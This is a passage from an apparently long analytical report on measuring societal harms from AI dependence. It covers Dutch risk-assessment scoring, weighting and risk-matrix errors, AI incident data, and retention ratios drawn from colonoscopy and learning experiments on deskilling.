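Suppose Dutch ministries and municipalities have handed most benefit and permit decisions to one AI system, and its supplier has secretly tuned it to favor certain companies. Few officials can still check a decision, so the damage to public administration is considerable. Several parties in parliament use the system to prepare legislation and judges rely on its case summaries, but both could manage without it, so the experts call the damage to parliament and the courts limited. They see no damage to public order or to constitutional rights. Three indicators are therefore affected, one of them considerably, which gives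 a grade of medium and the letter C.

Other panels could disagree widely with the original panel and still score the scenario C. One that saw no damage to parliament or the courts would have a single indicator with considerable damage, which is also a C. One that considered all three kinds of damage limited would start at B and move up to C because the problem had lasted more than six months. But if the original panel changed its mind only about the courts, and called their dependence considerable, the scenario would get a D, so a smaller disagreement can change the score by a whole class.

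As a measure of political agency, the criterion is better than the Swiss indicator for confidence in the state, because experts can record damage to a parliament that the public still trusts. It works best when somebody is doing the damage, since most of the causes ANV lists involve intimidation, bribery, violence, disinformation or covert influence. If tax revenue moved from wages to AI companies' profits and politicians slowly stopped needing voters, none of these would have to occur. A panel could still count the damage, because the list gives only examples, but it would have little guidance on how. The correction for duration stops at six months, so limited damage gets the same letter whether it lasts seven months or forever.

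The neighboring criterion, societal impact, would probably not capture such a change at all. Experts rate the public's emotions and behavior, and if these indicate different classes, they use the class for behavior. People's loss of influence would barely affect the score if they neither protested nor withdrew from society. ANV also assesses whether a crisis causes a marked break with the long-term trend in society, but this harm would itself be the long-term trend.

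Van der Horst and colleagues provided for slow harms with "process scenarios", which cover developments that nobody notices, that people notice but cannot control, or whose remedies would hurt too much in the short term to seem urgent. Such developments resemble what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. The worked example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection whose diagnosed cases in the Netherlands rose from 6,500 in 1994 to 22,000 in 2009. For each criterion, the experts list circumstances that could cause damage and assign a letter to each degree of severity. On the territory criterion, for instance, closing woods for a summer would score B if the closure were local and C if it were national. The experts then combine compatible circumstances into at most three variants, which represent the least damage, the most damage and the most likely course. Analysts could do the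 same for dependence on AI, but they would have to judge likelihood over five years, which is short for a process that might take decades.

### From letters to one number

In the 2012 method, analysts merge the ten letters into a total for each scenario and plot it against likelihood. The 2022 guidance has chapters on the criteria and on likelihood but none on weights, although ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023) still presents its overall results in a risk matrix. An agency can also leave the results separate. The 2019 edition from the national counterterrorism and security coordinator, NCTV's *National Risk Assessment* (2019), has a section for each criterion. But officials who want to know which of two scenarios is worse will have to combine the letters somehow, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

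total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is the number that stands for the letter on a criterion, and w is that criterion's weight. Suppose democracy has a weight of 0.2 and costs have a weight of 0.1. One more point of damage to democracy then raises the total as much as two more points of cost, so the ratio of the weights is an exchange rate. If a point of cost stands for €1 billion, the panel has valued a point of democratic damage at €2 billion, just as the Swiss office would with a marginal cost. Money is again the common unit, although nobody has had to defend the €2 billion figure.

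Even with equal weights, a criterion's importance depends on how the criteria are listed and grouped. Democracy counts for 10 percent of the total when there are ten equally weighted criteria and 5.6 percent when there are eighteen, so the longer list would have nearly halved its weight without anyone deciding to do so. If the panel instead gave equal weight to the six interests, democracy would stay at 5.6 percent and nature would rise from 5.6 to 16.7 percent.

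The numbers assigned to the letter scores matter as much as the weights. For example, two scenarios might be scored with every criterion weighted equally. In one, dependence on AI does catastrophic damage to democracy (E) and limited damage to daily life (A). In the other, a long power failure does very serious damage to both the economy and daily life (D for each).

| Values of A, B, C, D and E | AI dependence (E and A) | Power failure (D and D) | Ranked worse |
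|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 8 | Power failure |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 17 | 16 | AI dependence |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 82 | 54 | AI dependence |

The experts' letters are the same in every row. If each class is worth r times the class below it, the two scenarios tie when r⁴ + 1 = 2r³, at about r = 1.84. AI dependence ranks worse above that value, and the power failure ranks worse below it. The letters form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the classes, so they do not determine whether r should be above or below 1.84.

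Van der Horst and colleagues use logarithmic axes, on which the step from very serious to catastrophic is far larger than the step from limited to substantial. This spacing is closer to the tripling values than to scores of 1 to 5. They advise readers to compare scenarios by class, not by the exact distance between them. A bank supervisor could not follow that advice, because supervisors need the exact distance to the hurdle rate.

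The Dutch final report must include at least one sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary an assumption and check whether the ranking changes. With the values 1 to 5, for instance, AI dependence overtakes the power failure once democracy has more than 1.4 times the weight of the other criteria, because at 1.4 the two tie at 8 (5 × 1.4 + 1). Officials can reasonably disagree about whether democracy should have that much weight, and the analysis cannot resolve that disagreement.

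### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme learned how odd an unstated exchange rate between scores can be after it revised its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 the index was a simple average of three scores, so high income could make up for poor health, point for point. To limit this, the agency switched to a geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which falls to zero if any one score does.

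The economist Martin Ravallion worked out what the new formula implied in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). The health score is proportional to life expectancy above 20 years, and the income score to the logarithm of income divided by a minimum of $163 a year. The extra income per person that offsets a loss of one year of life expectancy is therefore roughly:

income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

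Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47 years. The formula therefore values an extra year of life there at 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents. Ravallion's figure was 51 cents, compared with almost $9,000 in the richest countries. By this measure, a policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean's life by a year and raised annual income by a dollar would count as an improvement in human development.

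The implied value of a year of life in Zimbabwe was so low because the country's income score was almost zero, and a geometric mean rises sharply with any improvement in a score that low. With the same minimums and maximums, the old average would have implied about $18. The change was designed to stop income from making up for poor health, but it greatly lowered the value placed on a year of life in Zimbabwe.

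Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi (2011) defended the new formula by arguing that the index describes development and is not something for governments to maximize, so its ratios are not valuations of life. That argument is fair for a published ranking but would be weaker for a stress test, where crossing a limit is supposed to make a government act.

### Floors, and weights that depend on the range

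Compensation is harmless when one result can make up for another, as when a bank covers loan losses with trading income. In a weighted sum, the absence of floods also offsets the loss of free elections, though it cannot do so in reality. With equal weights, values of 1 to 5, and zero for criteria that do not apply, a scenario that destroys Dutch democracy and does no other damage gets 5 points, while one with substantial damage (B) on three criteria gets 6. With the values that triple at each step, the totals are 81 and 9. This matters for all four AI harms, because a slow loss of influence or skill might affect very few of the eighteen criteria.

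With a floor, good scores on other criteria cannot compensate for a bad score on the criterion it protects. The Dutch government could decide, for example, that no scenario may reach D on democracy, whatever its other scores. A floor is the nearest equivalent to a hurdle rate, and it needs no common unit. However, it makes the boundary between classes very important. In the invented case of the tuned AI system, passing or failing would depend on whether the experts called the courts' dependence limited or considerable. A floor also does not help to rank two scenarios that both fail, and a government that sets many floors may not be able to afford to meet them all.

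If a government lets good scores on some criteria partly offset bad scores on others, it can choose the weights carefully with swing weighting, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards described in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). A panel imagines the worst outcome on every criterion at once and picks the criterion it would most want to restore to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the panel scores the other swings relative to it. If democracy gets 100, deaths 80 and costs 20, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

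These weights depend on the range between the best and worst outcomes. If class E on costs meant €500 billion instead of €50 billion, restoring the economy would be worth more, so the weight on costs should rise. The panel can't turn "democracy matters more than money" into a weight until someone specifies how much of each. Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), called ignoring the range the most common critical mistake in setting weights. Swing weighting makes the panel decide how much of one harm it would trade for another, but only if its members can picture the worst outcome. They can picture a flood, but a permanent loss of human influence to AI is much harder to picture because it has no precedent.

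### Errors in combining severity with likelihood

Officials often combine a severity class with a likelihood class in a grid called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox asked whether these matrices rank hazards correctly by expected loss, which is probability times loss. He assumed that every hazard has a true probability and a true loss. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They could also give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

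Such a reversal is easy to construct. Suppose probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, each scale is divided into five equal classes, and a hazard's score is the product of its two class numbers. A hazard with a probability of 0.41 and a loss of 0.41 is in class 3 on both scales and scores 9. A hazard with a probability of 0.39 and a loss of 0.79 is in classes 2 and 4 and scores 8. The second hazard has the lower score, but its expected loss is nearly twice as large, at about 0.31 compared with 0.17.

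Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can do worse than ranking at random when more severe hazards are rarer. National risks often follow this pattern, and van der Horst and colleagues describe the extremes of a scenario type as a likely event with a small impact and an unlikely event with a large one. Their diagram is better than a plain matrix because it shows calculated scores on continuous axes, but readers who follow their advice to look mainly at the classes are in effect using a grid of 25 cells.

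### Ranked severity in AI incident data

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to score AI harms from rankings alone, without assigning numbers to severity. They used 816 expert annotations of cases in the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. The annotations record the category of harm and the group that suffered it. They ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists (least serious) to the general public (most serious), and stressed that the ranking was only an illustration.

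Each category of harm has a score, called AIH, which is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of annotations against the rank of the groups. The score is high when the harm falls mainly on groups near the top of the ranking. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Autonomy scored second lowest, at 0.53, just above financial and business harm at 0.51.

The low score for autonomy doesn't show that losing autonomy is a mild harm, because the score depends on how the affected groups are ranked. In this dataset the category includes cases such as the unauthorized use of artists' work, and artists are the second most affected group but are ranked last. Vei and colleagues calculated that under other rankings autonomy could score anywhere from 0.19 to 0.80, and political and economic harm from 0.13 to 0.86. They also swapped up to five pairs of neighboring groups at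 random and found that the order of the categories hardly changed. Small disagreements about which groups matter most therefore have little effect on the results, but large ones can change them substantially.

The method also has the conversion problem. The area equals (average rank − 0.5) / 9, so a score of 0.85 means an average rank of about 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 9. Every step up the ranking therefore counts the same, as it does when an analyst converts the letters A to E into the numbers 1 to 5.

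A follow-up study, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), used the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The tracker rates the severity of each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. To analyze these three ratings together, the study started from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of all income the poorest 10, 20 or 30 percent of people earn. The further the curve bends away from a straight line, the more concentrated income is, and the Gini index expresses this as a number.

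A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities. The researcher plots every possible subset's share of the observations against its share of each quantity, then finds the smallest convex solid that contains all the points. In this study the observations were the five positive severity levels, and the quantities were the numbers of direct, indirect and inferred ratings at each level. The related Gini indices are therefore high whenever incidents are concentrated at one level, even the lowest.

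| Kind of harm | Direct severity (AIH) | Concentration (relative distance-Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The concentration index ranks the ten harms in the reverse order of direct severity, except for one neighboring pair. Environmental harm ranks first on concentration because nearly all incidents are rated 1 for it. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be about 0.462. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the five most concentrated harms, including damage to democracy, may deserve closer attention. The direct severity scores offer little support for this suggestion.

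Neither dataset is a good place to look for slow harms. Of the incidents in the MIT tracker, 567 involve malicious actors and 314 involve failures or limitations of AI systems. The human-computer interaction domain, which covers overreliance and loss of human agency, has 42, and socioeconomic and environmental harm has 24. Together those two domains make up 4.4 percent of the total. An incident database records only events that somebody noticed and reported. An accountant who never learns to audit causes no such event, and neither does a voter who adopts a chatbot's opinions. The low counts may mean these harms are rare, but the counts could be just as low if the harms were common and gradual.

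### A preparedness score before COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index is one of the few scores of this kind to have faced a real test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for epidemic readiness, using 140 questions in six categories with weights from an expert panel. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both went on to have far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which had come 35th.

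Early studies found the index was a poor predictor. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) reported that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded to the pandemic. In *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) studied 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

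Compensation may be part of the explanation. The United States ranked 175th on access to health care, yet had the highest total in the world. The index also measured capacities such as laboratories and emergency plans, which help only if a government uses them.

Later work has defended the index. A well-prepared country can look worse than it was because countries with good surveillance detect and report more of their deaths, and because rich countries have older populations, which were more vulnerable to the virus. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age. Countries with higher scores then had lower mortality, although the United States remained an outlier. Several members of the team had worked on the index or for its publishers, but their adjustments are reasonable. The *Lancet* study had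 also allowed for age and underreporting, but it examined infections and deaths per infection, while Ledesma and colleagues examined excess deaths across the whole population. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement.

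## Measuring retained skill when AI is removed from colonoscopy

A withdrawal test measures how well people do their usual work without AI, whereas the Global Health Security Index scored how well countries had prepared. The test result doesn't have to be converted into a monetary value or a letter grade, so this is the most direct way to score a loss of skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, because endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, already keep count of what they find.

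### Detection rates at four Polish centers

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. Some clinics now use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

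Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. Four Polish centers introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each center after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Nineteen endoscopists, with an average of 27.6 years' experience, performed the 1,443 colonoscopies compared, all without AI.

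| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | – |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) | 0.79 |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 1.02 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

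The retention ratio is performance without AI after a period of AI use, divided by performance before that use. For the detection rate it is:

22.4 / 28.4 ≈ 0.79

The endoscopists kept about 79 percent of their earlier detection rate. A standard approximation, which treats every colonoscopy as independent, gives a 95 percent interval of about 66 to 94 percent. The true loss could therefore be anywhere from about 6 percent to about a third of the earlier rate.

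For a single skill, a fall in the ratio from 0.9 to 0.8 is as large as a fall from 0.8 to 0.7. The Dutch letters lack this property. But the ratio is not a common unit across skills, so adding a ratio of 0.79 for finding adenomas to one of 0.9 for auditing accounts would be meaningless. Even within colonoscopy, the ratio depends on what the researcher counts. It is 0.79 for the detection rate and about 1 for advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. Endoscopists find so few advanced adenomas that the data would also be compatible with a fall or rise of nearly half.

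### What else changed in those months

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, soon after the centers introduced the software. The centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and their colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the extra work could have lowered the detection rate. He also asked whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits.

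The patients were also younger after the change, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. This matters because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it would miss a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered some remaining bias likely. She also noted that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

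The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men, though the men's drop could be chance. Rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones regardless of what happens in between.

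Even if the software did cause the fall, it may not be a loss of skill in the ordinary sense. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, described it as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practice that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was on, which suggested that they were waiting for the software to mark something.

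In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two coauthors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays some critics' objection that a real loss of skill should also have reduced the number of advanced adenomas detected. This objection would be strong if the study had found more advanced adenomas, but it found so few that it could easily have missed a decline.

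### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial comes closer to a true withdrawal test because the endoscopists did not get the AI back after it was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more (a polyp may or may not be an adenoma).

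| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.96 |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.14 |

Neither group changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears after adjustment for their patients, and three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer after AI was removed. The less experienced group had also been gaining experience for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss. The experienced group is the better comparison with Poland. Its odds ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12) is hard to reconcile with the Polish figure of 0.69, although the low end of the interval would still allow a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent.

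Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the experienced Norwegians did their final set of colonoscopies an average of about four months after the set with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. But a stress test measures performance at its lowest point, and the first day of an AI outage would be more like an AI-free day in Poland than the final set in Norway.

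A Japanese center found no decline over a longer period. It put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023 (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). The study used propensity scores to match 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of 25 percent or more kept them high, and the others showed no significant change. The matching makes the two groups of patients comparable, but the deskilling finding depends on the three-year trend, and ordinary practice could have offset a loss of skill during that time.

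*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and cancers more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Such a large difference could also mean that the matching missed something about the patients. But if the letter is right, a doctor could become worse at finding the most dangerous growths while their detection rate held steady, and the retention ratio would stay close to 1.

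*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI, but six people are too few to settle much. Evidence of deskilling is also limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. The figure of 0.79 is best treated as a possible short-run effect at four centers, not as the rate at which doctors lose skill.

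### Taking AI away in controlled experiments

Researchers can rule out most of these alternative explanations by randomly assigning who gets AI, but they have done this mainly with short tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

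| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in solved problems was statistically significant in each experiment, but the first experiment probably exaggerates it. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers, so the control group lost many more of its weaker members. The second experiment used a pretest without AI instead. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

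The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users in the second experiment who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

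It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from lost skill. Participants earned the same regardless of how many problems they solved, and in the first experiment the extra skipping could account for up to 9 of the 17 points. People who have just lost a chatbot may not feel like working out three-step fractions. This distinction matters less in an outage, since the work stays undone either way, but a government would address low motivation differently from lost ability. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts or grows with daily use.

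Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning at work by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17 percent lower, which Shen and Tamkin equate with two grade points, and on average they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Among AI users, average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 percent in the three usage patterns that involved asking for explanations or thinking through concepts, and between 24 and 39 percent in the other three.

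Newer experiments show similar effects. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Two days later, 65 percent of those who had worked without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 45 percent of the AI group, and 41 percent of the AI group recalled nothing. However, the students without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may be why they remembered more.

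The loss may also be preventable. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practiced fractions with or without an AI assistant, then took a test without AI. Some of the AI users received feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success in the final test by about half. Extra points for working independently had no detectable effect. Any retention ratio therefore describes people using a particular product in a particular way, and changing the product could change the ratio.

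### Bans and outages as natural experiments

An outage takes AI away from everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer for an experiment. The best-studied case is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the ban.

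That figure did not generalize. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the same ban in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* and found that its effects depended on experience. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but less experienced programmers improved on both without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's code was often faulty then, and beginners may have had trouble spotting the mistakes. AI systems write much better code now, so the same ban today could have a very different effect.

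Even a clear fall in output during the ChatGPT ban would not have shown that Italians had lost any skill. The ban came about four months after ChatGPT's release, so not many people had depended on it for long, and the comparison was with output just before the ban, when people could still use it. A programmer who normally delegates half the typing will produce less on the first day without AI even if they can program as well as ever. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that researchers who use natural experiments often lack data on individual tasks, which makes it hard to tell why output changed. Outages are better suited to measuring disruption, since measuring lost skill would require results for the same people from before they began to use AI.

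### Lost skills, missing skills and slower work

Different problems can produce the same ratio. Suppose an accounting firm plants 25 errors in a set of accounts and asks three auditors to find them without AI.

| Auditor | Result without AI | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Finds 15 errors in 3 hours | Her own result before AI: 20 errors in 3 hours | 0.75 |
| Ben | Finds 15 errors in 3 hours | Trainees who learned without AI: 20 errors in 3 hours | 0.75 |
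| Clara | Finds 20 errors in 4 hours | Her own result before AI: 20 errors in 3 hours | 0.75 |

Ana has lost a skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word deskilling only for this case, in which a person gets worse at something they could once do. Ben joined the firm after it adopted AI and never acquired the skill. Clara is as good as ever but slower, and her ratio is 0.75 only because it counts errors found per hour. The firm could give Ana regular practice, but it would have to train Ben from the beginning. It need only give Clara more time, unless the work is urgent.

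If the Polish result is real, it is like Ana's case. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are like Ben, because they had never used Trio. Their earlier performance would be almost zero, so instead of dividing by it, the only sensible comparison is with people who learned without AI. The fraction experiments fall in between, since adults learned fractions at school but the control group had just done more practice.

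A drop in speed can look like the colonoscopy result. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reports three field experiments in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26 percent more tasks when they had an AI coding assistant. If they lost the assistant and returned to their old pace, they would complete 1 / 1.26, or 79 percent, as many tasks as they did with it. This is the same 0.79 ratio as in Poland, even though the developers would not have lost any skill.

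Skills that people never acquire are the hardest to track. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, while usage data from AI products covers millions of people but doesn't show what they learn. Tracking will get harder once nearly all trainees use AI, because a firm will then have no recent trainees like those Ben was compared with and will need results recorded earlier. A government that wants to run such a test in 2035 should therefore be testing trainees now.

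### Past performance, performance with AI, or a required minimum

The baseline can change the result even when everyone agrees on the skill. The same Polish detection rate of 22.4 percent gives three ratios.

| Baseline | Detection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The same endoscopists before AI | 28.4% | 0.79 |
| Colonoscopies with AI in the later period | 25.3% | 0.88 |
| US target | 35% | 0.64 |

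Past performance is the right baseline for asking whether AI use caused a loss of skill. Comparing current performance with it is like measuring capital depletion in a bank stress test. This works only if past performance was measured, and using it as the baseline means assuming that it was good enough. A hospital whose doctors were poor before AI and are equally poor now would have a ratio of current to past performance equal to 1.

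Dividing doctors' unaided detection rate by their rate with AI shows how much worse the service would become in an outage. But this ratio is a misleading measure of skill because it falls whenever the AI improves. If better software raised the detection rate with AI from 25 to 50 percent and the doctors' own rate stayed at 25, the ratio would drop from 1 to 0.5. The ratio can also hide a loss of skill. At the Polish centers, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent in the later period. But the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they had any AI, so lost skill may have lowered both later figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing AI with unaided doctors may have overstated AI's benefits for this reason, if those doctors had already grown used to it.

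A required minimum, like a hurdle rate, shows whether people can still do the job, regardless of how well they did it before. The Polish centers would have failed the US target even before AI, when their ratio was 0.81. Zhou notes that Poland has no set target of its own, so failing the American one is weak evidence of dependence on AI. As in a bank stress test, an analyst needs to compare results with both the minimum and past performance, because a skilled profession could decline a lot and still be well above the minimum.

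Where people rarely make mistakes, the retention ratio can make a serious decline look minor. If officials checking benefit claims used to get 98 out of 100 right and now get 94, the ratio is 0.96, even though wrong decisions have tripled from 2 to 6 per 100. For such work, the minimum standard should cap the error rate instead of requiring a share of past performance.

### Celestial navigation and the skills worth testing

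A very low ratio does not necessarily mean that anyone has lost power. Sharma and colleagues (2026), who studied chatbot conversations for signs of disempowerment, argue that satellite navigation (GPS) made it unnecessary for most sailors to navigate by the stars, and that losing this skill did not disempower them.

The objection is correct, but it depends on favorable facts about ships. A captain who cannot use a sextant still decides where to go, can check the screen against the coastline, the water's depth and a second receiver, and could relearn the sextant from a book. Where the backup matters more, people have kept the skill or brought it back. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an attacker might disable GPS.

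An official who relies on AI to decide benefit claims may be in a worse position. If the official can no longer work out what a claimant is owed, a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one, and there is no outside reference to check it against. The official still has the authority to overrule the system but no good basis for doing so in any particular case, so the loss of skill is also a loss of human oversight.

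A test should cover the skills people need to notice and correct a bad decision, the skills somebody would need within hours or days of an outage, and the skills that other important skills depend on. Liu and colleagues make this last point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but which children must understand before they can learn algebra. A test can leave out skills that people could relearn in time or that a few specialists could maintain for everyone, or it can test only those specialists. Most sailors would then not be tested on celestial navigation, nor most adults on mental arithmetic.

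Programming studies show how to separate the important part of a job from the rest. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need in order to supervise AI. They left out writing code, partly because an AI query can easily fix a syntax error. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) used a more realistic task. After participants built a working course enrollment system, the experimenters silently switched off the AI and introduced a fault. Participants then had 30 minutes to find and fix it by hand. A benefits agency could do something similar with a faulty batch of claims. A different test is needed to find out whether its staff would notice the fault while the AI was still running and appeared to be working.

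Regular tests could also be part of the remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule periods of work without AI so that doctors keep their skills. If one AI-free day a month raised a hospital's retention ratio from 0.79 to 0.9, managers could weigh that gain against the extra adenomas missed on those days. Nobody has yet shown how much unaided practice doctors would need to maintain their skills.

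People can also lose influence without losing any skill. The managers who let AI systems choose their suppliers might still judge suppliers as well as before, and so have a retention ratio of 1. A political party could stop listening to voters who can still form and defend an opinion. To detect either change, an analyst would have to find out whose choices still affect the outcome.

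## Counting who decides in RAND's model of human agency

One way to find out whose choices still affect an outcome is to list the groups that could settle the decision and see who belongs to them. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) turned this idea into a set of metrics in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American policy research organization. They study collective human agency, which RAND defines, according to *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary on the Christian news site The Washington Stand, as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. The concept is close to political agency but also covers decisions outside government.

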